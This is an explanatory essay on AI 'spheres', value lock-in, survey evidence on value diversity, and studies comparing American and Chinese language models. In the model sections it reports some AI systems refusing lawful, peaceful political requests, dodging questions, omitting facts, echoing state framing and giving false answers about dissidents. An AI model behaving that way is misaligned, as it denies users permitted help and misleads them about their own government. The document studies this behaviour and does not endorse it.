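# Whether diversity between AI spheres compensates for uniformity within them

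## What are AI spheres, and what could make up for uniformity inside them?

An AI sphere is a territory or population in which one dominant power chooses the main AI systems and sets the rules they enforce. That power could be a state, an alliance of states or conceivably a company. The prospect of such spheres depends largely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A ruler with AGI could staff schools, courts and police with machines built to follow the ruler's values, and might hold a society to those values for far longer than any past regime did. If a few powers gain this kind of control and none can conquer the rest, the world ends up divided into several spheres that differ from their neighbours but are much the same throughout.

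Everybody inside an AI sphere lives under one set of values, and it is far from obvious that differences between spheres make up for this. A world of several spheres can nonetheless look tolerable compared with one power ruling the planet, because no single ideology has won and humanity as a whole still lives in more than one way.

A related idea predates the current race for AGI. Gardels, in *A Diverse World Of Sovereign AI Zones*, traces it to the theorist Benjamin Bratton, whose book *The Stack* described computing as splitting into "hemispheres", each with its own layers of energy and raw materials, cloud services, user identification and interfaces. A sphere is more than this infrastructure because it also includes a ruler and a population that has to live by the ruler's values.

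Between-sphere diversity means differences in values and institutions from one sphere to another. Within-sphere uniformity means the absence of such differences among the people and institutions inside one sphere. Both come in degrees. Exit means leaving a society for another that will admit you. Exit is realistic if a person knows of it, can afford it, can survive it and is able to want it. The last condition is needed because a person whose every teacher, adviser and news source came from one power may never form the wish to leave, even if the law permits it.

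### A world of three spheres

Imagine 300 million people in three territories of 100 million each. Three ideals attract them: devotion to a single faith, free trade in everything, and a life of shared property. At the start, the three ideals have equal numbers of followers in every territory, so the devout, the traders and the sharers live on the same streets.

Then a different power takes over each of the three territories and builds its AI systems around one ideal. In the first territory, Abbey, AI teachers teach every child the faith and AI courts apply religious law. In the second, Bazaar, AI systems enforce every contract, and nobody may hold property in common or close a market for a holy day. In the third, Commune, AI systems allocate all work and goods. Two generations later, everyone lives by the local ideal.

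Before the takeover, two people picked at random from this world's whole population had a 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or two in three, chance of living by different ideals. Two generations after it, that chance is the same. For two people from the same territory, however, the chance has fallen from two in three to zero. All the variety that used to lie within territories now lies between them, so a global headcount would show no change.

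### Three things that diversity might make up for

That headcount measures variety across the whole world, meaning how many ways of life exist and how many people follow each. Someone might value this variety for its own sake, as people value the survival of languages, or as insurance, since nobody is sure which way of life is best. For the three big ideals, the differences between the three spheres fully make up for the uniformity within them by this measure.

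It does worse with everything else. Suppose that each territory also had fifty small communities before the takeover, such as nomads and hermits, with a few thousand members each. No great power would build a sphere around one of these communities, and a world of perfectly uniform spheres can hold only as many ways of life as it has spheres, which here is three. The mixed street disappears too, because living among people who disagree with you is itself a way of life that a uniform sphere cannot contain.

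The losses of individuals are a separate matter. On the day of the takeover, two thirds of the people in each territory, 200 million altogether, live under an ideal they reject. Abbey doesn't help a devout woman in Bazaar if guards stop her at the border or she has never heard of the place, and a happy believer a thousand miles away doesn't reduce her loss. Being able to leave might reduce it. If all 200 million could move and did, the remaining losses would be what people gave up to move, which can be a lot (a home, a trade, elderly parents), and the disappointment of anyone who wanted a life that none of the three spheres offers.

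Two generations later, nobody in Bazaar complains. Whether the loss has disappeared depends on whether a grandchild who would have flourished in Abbey, but cannot now imagine wanting to live there, has lost anything. People who think so will insist that residents have a realistic way to leave, and they won't accept contentment as proof that all is well.

Finally, diversity between spheres could help humanity correct its moral mistakes, but only if some sphere does better and the others can notice and follow. Slavery was once accepted across much of the world, and it is reasonable to suspect that some practice accepted today is as bad. Suppose the treatment of farm animals is such a mistake, and all three spheres make it. Commune then gives up the practice and finds that it can still feed itself well. If the AI systems of Abbey and Bazaar screen out foreign news and protect the founding values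 from revision, the discovery stays in Commune. Variety between the spheres has increased, if anything, but 200 million people go on making the mistake. It is also possible that no sphere does better. Before the takeover, every territory had a few people who objected to the way farmers treated animals. Once uniformity has removed them, even perfect communication between spheres doesn't help, because no sphere has a better view to share.

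The three losses don't always occur together. With open borders and frozen values, everyone moves to the sphere that suits them best, the big ideals survive, and few people feel trapped, but the shared mistake may last forever. With closed borders and open-minded rulers, Abbey and Bazaar might study Commune and copy it after forty years. That would correct the mistake, but too late for the people who had spent those years under an ideal they hated. And a single sphere covering the whole planet could, in principle, satisfy every resident while wiping out variety. A claim that diversity between spheres compensates for uniformity within them is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which loss is being compensated for.

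### When frozen spheres count as lock-in

Much of the worry about AI and values concerns value lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in as happening at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up adopting many different values before that time, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside the subset. The lock-in need not be permanent, but the paper considers periods of at least millions of years.

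Global value lock-in doesn't require powerful actors to agree, because the definition refers to the "subset" of values still open to those actors taken together, and a subset can have more than one member. If forty ideals once had a serious chance of guiding a great power, and the three that did so are now frozen, the set is much reduced and this is global value lock-in, even though the three ideals are rivals. If only four ideals ever had a chance, keeping three is hardly a drastic reduction, and the definition probably isn't met, although each sphere is just as rigid. If Abbey and Bazaar freeze while Commune stays open to new ideas, there is no global lock-in, because one powerful actor might still adopt something new, even though two thirds of humanity live in frozen societies. The definition gives no threshold for "much-reduced", so reasonable people could disagree about the middling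 cases.

An older definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, covers key aspects of a civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid it because it requires specifying who would make the change and what they are able to do. In Abbey, for example, nothing would stop the AI systems from rewriting the religious law tomorrow, but their designers built them never to want to, so it is unclear whether the law is impossible to change. The newer definition avoids this question because it requires only that change is very unlikely.

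As its authors concede, the newer definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a good argument. That difference is most of what matters for correcting moral mistakes. The definition also covers only powerful actors, so the 200 million unwilling subjects of the three-sphere world don't affect the result. It is a rough measure of the part of the stock of variety that has power behind it. Showing that a world of several spheres escapes global value lock-in does not show that its inhabitants are well treated.

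### The main positions

Robert Nozick described a meta-utopia, a framework in which many communities pursue different ideals and people choose among them. His admirers hold that diversity between communities is enough if people have a real choice. Defenders of an archipelago, a world of self-governing communities with few or no common rules, ask mainly that communities tolerate one another and let people leave. Critics of both answer that a right to leave is worth little to children, the poor and anyone brought up not to want it. Followers of John Stuart Mill value separate societies as "experiments in living", ways of life that some people try and others can learn from. Some researchers who study group learning favour transient diversity, in which a group stays varied long enough to explore its options and then adopts the better ones.

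Some people who think about the very long run prefer several fixed value systems to one, partly as a hedge and partly because holders of different values could engage in moral trade, an exchange that improves the world according to both parties' differing moral views. Others think a few fixed systems would be nearly as bad as one, since the best values may be missing from all of them. People also disagree about whether the spheres would last. Some expect contact and rivalry to keep them changing, while others expect them to stay as they are because of defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than taking it.

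### How far AI spheres exist in December 2026

Today's AI spheres are incomplete, and their boundaries are porous. No country is a full AI sphere, though the United States and China have the strongest claims to be the centre of one.

The United States leads most clearly in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates that runs to November 2026, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American lead in models is smaller. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence. It had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

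Neither country fits the definition neatly. It is hard to name a single dominant power in the United States, because Washington controls exports while competing companies own the machines. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. China's computing power is partly American, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's total. Both countries also depend on Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

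Models cross borders even more easily than chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it locally, and in 2026 the best of these were only about four months behind the best closed models, by Epoch AI's measure. Gardels quotes the writer Dang Nguyen, who argues that this movement of models undermines the picture of two superpower blocs and describes Vietnam's attempt to build its own "core tech stack", neither American nor Chinese. A world in which medium-sized countries can do that is quite different from the three-sphere world.

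Governments are nevertheless raising the barriers between spheres. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. They did agree that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States wanted to "de-risk" and did not want to decouple the two economies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). With continuing trade and a shared rule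 on military AI, the two countries have much more contact than Abbey and Bazaar need have.

Europe wants to depend less on both. European leaders fear that foreign suppliers could use their technology as a weapon against Europeans (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion of public money for seven "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed at the time, and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). By the end of November the Commission was aiming higher, for 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (Cuomo, 2026, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*). Europe 2031's *Compute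 Forecast* uses a much lower figure for Europe, about 5% of AI computing power in 2031, compared with 15% for China. If the forecast is more accurate than the target, Europe will have its own AI laws but will run much of its AI on foreign-owned computers.

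## How much of the variety in human values lies between blocs?

Abbey, Bazaar and Commune began with the same mix of people, but real countries already differ from one another. If most of the world's variety in values lay between countries, uniform spheres built along national lines would destroy little of it. For decades, researchers have used international surveys to estimate the split, and by nearly every estimate most of the variety lies within countries.

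### Splitting the variance

The usual measure of variety is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In a population made up of groups, the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages, both weighted by group size. The between-group share is the variance of the group averages divided by the total variance. It is zero if all groups have the same average, and 100% if everyone agrees with their own group and the groups disagree.

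Suppose people in two equally large blocs rate, from 0 to 10, how far family duty should come before personal wishes. The average answer is 4 in one bloc and 6 in the other, and the variance within each bloc is 4 (a standard deviation of 2). Each bloc's average is 1 away from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between blocs is 1. The total variance is therefore 5, of which 20% lies between blocs. If each ruler then brought everyone in their bloc to its average, only the variance between blocs would remain, and 80% of the original variance would be gone.

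The within-bloc figure also measures how badly the official position suits the residents. It is the mean squared distance between their original views and the average that the ruler imposes, and this misfit is 4. Open borders would reduce it. If opinions follow a bell curve, 31% of people are closer to the other bloc's position than to their own bloc's. Even if all of them moved, the misfit would only fall to about 2.4.

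But rulers don't have to pick the average. Suppose one fixes its bloc at 0 and the other at 10. Both blocs then lie 5 from the mean, so the variance is 25, five times what it was when people made up their own minds. Measured by variance alone, this is the most diverse of the three situations, even though only two positions are left and the misfit has risen to 20.

A second measure, the effective number of distinct positions, avoids that mistake. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of people who hold each position. This equals the number of equally common positions that would give two randomly chosen people the same chance of differing. Three ideals with a third of the population each have an effective number of 3. If one ideal has 90% of the population and two others have 9% and 1%, the effective number is only about 1.2.

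| Situation | Variance | Effective number of positions | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 5 | about 8 | 0 |
| Blocs uniform at 4 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Blocs uniform at 0 and 10 | 25 | 2 | 20 |

(The 8 assumes whole-number answers that follow a bell curve in each bloc.)

The effective number also has weaknesses. It doesn't measure how far apart the positions are, and small communities barely affect it. If the 150 small communities in the three-sphere example had 3,000 members each, losing all of them would lower the effective number only from 3.01 to 3, while a plain count of ways of life would fall from 153 to 3. Someone who cares about rare ways of life therefore needs the plain count.

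### What surveys show about the split

Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has collected national samples' views on religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. Several teams have analysed it with the fixation index, a statistic from population genetics. The index measures how much less likely two people are to answer a question differently if they come from the same group than if they are drawn from the whole population. If the chance is 46% within groups and 50% in the whole population, the index is 4/50, or 8%. For a yes-or-no question, the index equals the share of variance that lies between groups.

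*Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) calculated the index for 76 countries, using the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. Only 7.4% of the variety lay between countries. Within a country, an average of 1.2% lay between ethnic groups. Two random residents of the same country gave different answers to a random question 53% of the time on average, from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Richer and more democratic countries tended to have more internal variety, so they would have more to lose from uniformity.

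Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) had earlier reached nearly the same figure in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope...*, which asked whether competition between large groups could have favoured cooperation. That kind of selection works only if groups differ. According to Desmet and colleagues, Bell's team compared 150 pairs of neighbouring countries and found an average cultural index of 0.08, roughly ten times the genetic one. The team suspected that its cultural estimates were too low, according to a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*. Even if the true figure were twice as high, more than four fifths of the variety would lie within countries.

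An index of 8% can still reflect important differences. A yes-or-no question would produce that index if 64% of people in one country and 36% in another said yes. The majorities are on opposite sides, so two democracies could pass opposite laws even though their people's views overlap heavily. Surveys of individual opinion can therefore understate how much the institutions of two spheres differ.

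Small differences between groups can also be dangerous. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnic groups differed more in their values. Overall diversity of values had only a weak effect, and if anything reduced conflict. Rival spheres might behave differently from ethnic groups inside one state, but these results are a reason to doubt that keeping total variety the same makes it harmless to move variety from within groups to between them.

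Psychologists who ask about broad values, such as security or achievement, get similar results. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three datasets that each measured values differently: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. Country explained on average 2–12% of the differences between individuals, according to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence, so a sphere built around those values would override few people's priorities, at least in the abstract. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that a culture shares, and it is also the value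 most likely to affect how residents feel about living in a uniform sphere.

Other estimates of the share of variation between countries are higher. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores countries on traits such as individualism. About 80% of the variation lay within countries, the same split as in the two-bloc example. Yet Hofstede had found that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey.

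Noise probably explains part of this spread. People who answer carelessly, or change their minds from week to week, add to the variance within their country without adding to the real variety of values there. An index that averages several questions cancels some of the noise, which raises the share of variance that lies between countries. If half of the within-bloc variance of 4 in the two-bloc example were noise, the true between-bloc share would be a third instead of a fifth. The lowest published figures are therefore likely to be too low, but most of the variety would lie between countries only if there were a great deal of noise.

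Countries can also differ much more on some subjects than an average over hundreds of questions would suggest. *Emancipating Sexuality*, a study of 93 societies, scored acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce from 0 to 1. The national average was 0.03 in Bangladesh and 0.67 in Denmark.

### The distance between the United States and China

In a world with two leading AI powers, the most relevant comparison is between them. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) also used the fixation index, applying it to answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries to measure each country's cultural distance from the United States and from China. Because some cultures favour extreme answers more than others, they merged replies such as "agree" and "strongly agree". This makes their distances conservative, since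 merging hides differences in how strongly two countries hold the same view.

The distance between the United States and China was 0.150. The United States was 0.026 from Canada and 0.234 from Egypt, while China was 0.057 from Vietnam and 0.262 from Qatar. Every country was less than 0.3 from both powers.

The distance of 0.150 between the two countries means that either about 15% or about 7.5% of the variety lies between them, depending on which version of the formula produced the published numbers. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of groups minus one, which doubles the result when there are only two groups, so the share would be about 7.5%. But the paper's illustration gives two completely opposed populations a distance of exactly 1, where the printed formula would give 2, which suggests a share of about 15%. Either way, at least 85% of the variety in the two populations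 lies inside one country or the other.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within the largest populations. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. By this measure, a uniform sphere covering only India would erase more regional difference than one covering the whole European Union. The American regions closely resemble one another, but people within each region still disagree about a great deal.

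### Are countries growing apart?

The split of variety in values between and within countries can change. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tracked answers to 40 survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The standard deviation of the countries' average answers rose over time for 27 of the 40 questions.

Differences between countries grew most on tolerance and obedience. The standard deviation between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%, so the variance grew almost sixfold. In their countries' first surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 18% and 49% in the latest surveys.

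Some of the raw increase could reflect changes in which countries took part, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis for 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries grew more distinct between the 1990s and the 2000s but showed no significant change after that. Jackson and Medvedev's other models suggest a gradual slowdown. The trend of the 1990s is therefore a poor basis for predicting that civilisations will keep growing more distinct.

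Neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength over the period, from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. These results suggest that the share of variation that lies between countries has grown for questions like divorce and homosexuality, though Jackson and Medvedev did not calculate that share.

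They did find that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians have formed a consensus on accepting divorce and abortion, and people in China and Ghana have formed one around different values. India and South Africa are divided, and their averages lie closer to those of other countries. The association is weak, and some of it may be arithmetic, because the average of a divided country tends to fall near the middle of the scale. The finding is therefore little evidence that making a population agree would create a new way of life and so add to the diversity between countries.

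### From nearly 200 countries to a few blocs

An AI sphere could cover dozens of countries, and nobody has surveyed such a thing. One conclusion follows from the arithmetic alone. If every bloc consists of whole countries, the variance between countries has two parts: differences between countries in the same bloc, and differences between the blocs. The share between blocs can therefore never exceed the share between countries, which is 7.4% on Desmet and colleagues' estimate. (The American–Chinese figure can be higher because it leaves out all the countries in the middle.)

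How far the share falls below that ceiling depends on which countries are grouped together. More of the difference between countries would show up as difference between blocs if the blocs were made up of neighbours than if they cut across regions. Japan, an American ally, is about as far from the United States (0.115) as from China (0.118) on Muthukrishna and colleagues' scales, so its values are little help in predicting which bloc it would join.

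Suppose that every country becomes uniform at its own average, and that the countries then merge into three uniform blocs. The first step removes more than 90% of the variance. The second removes less than 10% of the original variance, but it cuts the number of possible ways of life from nearly 200 to three, which should worry anyone who cares about the range of options.

Measuring variety one question at a time misses the loss of combinations of answers. The Desmet figures imply that the effective number of answers to a typical question is about 2.1 within a country and 2.3 in the world. Two uniform blocs that disagreed about everything would have an effective number of 2 on every question, which is almost as high. But people combine their answers in many ways. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations, and the two blocs would leave only two of them. A woman who prays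 daily, wants obedient children and supports legal abortion might find each of her opinions in one bloc or the other but the combination in neither. This is one reason to look beyond averages and describe a culture by how many of its people hold each set of priorities, as Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) recommend in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*.

Surveys also miss some of the variety between countries. Comparing answers requires questions that make sense everywhere, and Desmet and colleagues dropped 74 that applied to only one country. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that Indigenous peoples may be missing from the samples. People who endorse the same value can also live by it differently. When Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for situations in which particular values matter, the typical behaviour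 the students described differed between countries. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. Two spheres could therefore both promise "equality" and organise family life quite differently.

The most serious limit of surveys is that they describe people's current opinions, while an AI sphere's values would depend on what its ruler chose to enforce. On a scale from 0 to 10, rulers could push their blocs to opposite ends or all settle on 5. The present split is therefore a fair guide to how much variety uniformity would destroy inside each sphere, but a poor one to how far apart the spheres would end up. That distance may depend more on the spheres' AI systems, whose values researchers can also measure.

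## How different are the AI systems of rival blocs?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn from large collections of text. Developers then train the models further to give the kinds of answers they want. A model can acquire a political slant at either stage. In a full AI sphere, systems like these would teach children and advise courts, so comparing today's American and Chinese models is the closest available substitute for measuring how much spheres would differ.

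American and Chinese models treat Chinese politics very differently, but they write much the same slogans and metaphors.

### How models describe politicians

A model's stated political opinions often change with the wording of the question, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used an indirect test in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a fresh conversation and rated how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The team labelled the figures by what they stood for, such as free markets or the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label.

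A single axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and those from models built for Arabic speakers fell at the far conservative end. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably. The Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

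Some of that gap comes from the language, since the same model gave different ratings in different languages. Models from the same bloc also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to supporters of the United States and Europe, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to supporters of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suspect this is because Alibaba wants to compete abroad and Baidu sells mainly at home.

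All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has measured how much of their variation lies within blocs and how much lies between them, as researchers have done for people. Each model also scored its own writing, so a model that scores strictly could appear to write more harshly than it does. But generally strict scoring would not affect only Hong Kong's opposition.

### What models refuse to discuss

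The largest differences between blocs are in how often models refuse to answer. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% (ChatGLM), 32% (Ernie Bot), 36% (DeepSeek) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

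Chinese models also gave some strange answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology is not the main reason for it. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before then. Pan and Xu do not treat this as proof that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may explain why it refused less often.

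Newer models show the same pattern. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They gave the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

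| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, laid out a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for the same petition in a Chinese city it pointed the user to official channels. Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people (59.7%) than with expressing an opinion (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found that human censors on Chinese social media had a similar priority, tolerating a good deal of criticism but removing posts that could lead to collective action.

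When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank by about 42 percentage points. This was partly because the models dodged some requests instead of refusing them. Of the Chinese-language answers to political requests, 23% dodged the question without refusing, compared with 2% in English. But counting the dodges as refusals didn't remove the difference between the languages.

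Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. However, randomly shuffling the eight models' nationalities would produce a result that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference vanished when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini. So there is strong evidence that Chinese models are guarded about China, but little that they are guarded about politics in general.

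Some Chinese, Russian and American models are more likely to refuse to describe political figures from their own country. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures by 14 models from 2024. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person was Chinese, and two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. If this pattern holds generally, foreign models are the better source for citizens who want to know about their own rulers. In this way, diversity between blocs could make up for uniformity within them, but only where people can reach foreign models. China, for example, began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

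Only 3.3% of the answers that Noels and colleagues collected were refusals, but that count misses answers that leave information out. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, for example, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted facts about them that most other models mentioned. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, likewise found few refusals but many answers that left out criticism or replaced it with the state's framing.

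### Where models give the same answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", from real conversations in English and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning get a similarity score close to 1.

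The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

A score of 0.71 may mean little more than that both models answered the same question. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with clearly different ideas. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8.

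Some sameness remains even after this criticism. In the original study, same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether human writers would have given much more varied answers.

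The missing human baseline matters less when comparing blocs, because DeepSeek's similarity scores with Alibaba's model and with GPT-4o come from the same requests, so anything that inflates one should inflate the other about equally. The two scores differ by 0.01. This single comparison of now-old models shows no sign of a Chinese style of answering everyday requests.

### Can both findings hold?

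Two AI systems can be similar on average and still differ sharply on rare requests, because rare requests barely affect the average. Suppose an American and a Chinese model have a similarity of 0.81 on ordinary requests and only 0.3 on politically sensitive ones, and that one request in fifty is sensitive. Their overall similarity is then 0.80. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the models were interchangeable, even though a dissident asking about sensitive topics would find one of them useless.

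It is still unclear, though, how much models from rival blocs differ on moral questions that no government guards. These include the questions on which surveys find that countries differ most, such as whether children should be obedient or whether homosexuality is acceptable. Requests for slogans and metaphors seldom touch on these questions. Ratings of politicians do so indirectly, and there the models differed by language and company as well as by bloc.

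Part of the overlap probably comes from shared training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of the kind of web text that companies use for training. In the Chinese part, 1.64% of the documents closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

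American companies' training data includes the Chinese government's words, though the companies don't intend to promote them. When Waight and colleagues gave widely used commercial models the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it between 3% and 10% of the time. The team also had nine people compare Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of the comparisons. The team got similar results when it repeated its commercial-model tests on the newest models in 2026.

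Across 37 countries, the less free a country's media were, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government. This weakens the hope that people can learn about their own country from a foreign model. Someone in China who manages to reach an American chatbot and writes in Chinese will get a fuller answer than a Chinese model would give, but it will still tend to be more favourable to the government than an answer in English.

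### Does using AI make people more alike?

Similar models matter more if they make their users similar too. Experiments on people would provide the best evidence of this. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key, and the rest wrote alone.

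With the suggestions, the Indians wrote more like the Americans. They chose Western foods more often and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort, presumably because they had less to correct.

The experiment was small, with 24 to 36 people in each group, and it measured what people wrote while the suggestions were on the screen, so it cannot show whether their tastes changed. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing with a model that favoured one opinion moved people's own views towards that opinion. The Indians moved towards the culture best represented in the model. If India had its own models, trained mainly on the writing of one region or class, the same mechanism could make Indians more alike while preserving their differences from Americans. Whether writing aids reduce variety within blocs or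 between them therefore depends on whose model people use.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a slower process, in which models learn from their users while the users learn from the models. They start with a mathematical argument in which several people estimate an unknown quantity, each from their own imperfect observations. They all tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as fresh evidence, though it already contains their own opinion, and becomes more confident. The AI includes this extra confidence in its next report, and the cycle repeats.

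What happens next depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, new observations outweigh the feedback and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the feedback between the AI and its users amplifies itself, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. In practice, people may trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, and they can check facts elsewhere.

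In the model, chance errors in the early observations determine which false belief a group ends up with. Two blocs with separate AI systems could therefore become certain of different things even if their people and circumstances were identical. The diversity between them would come from chance rather than from anything either bloc had learned.

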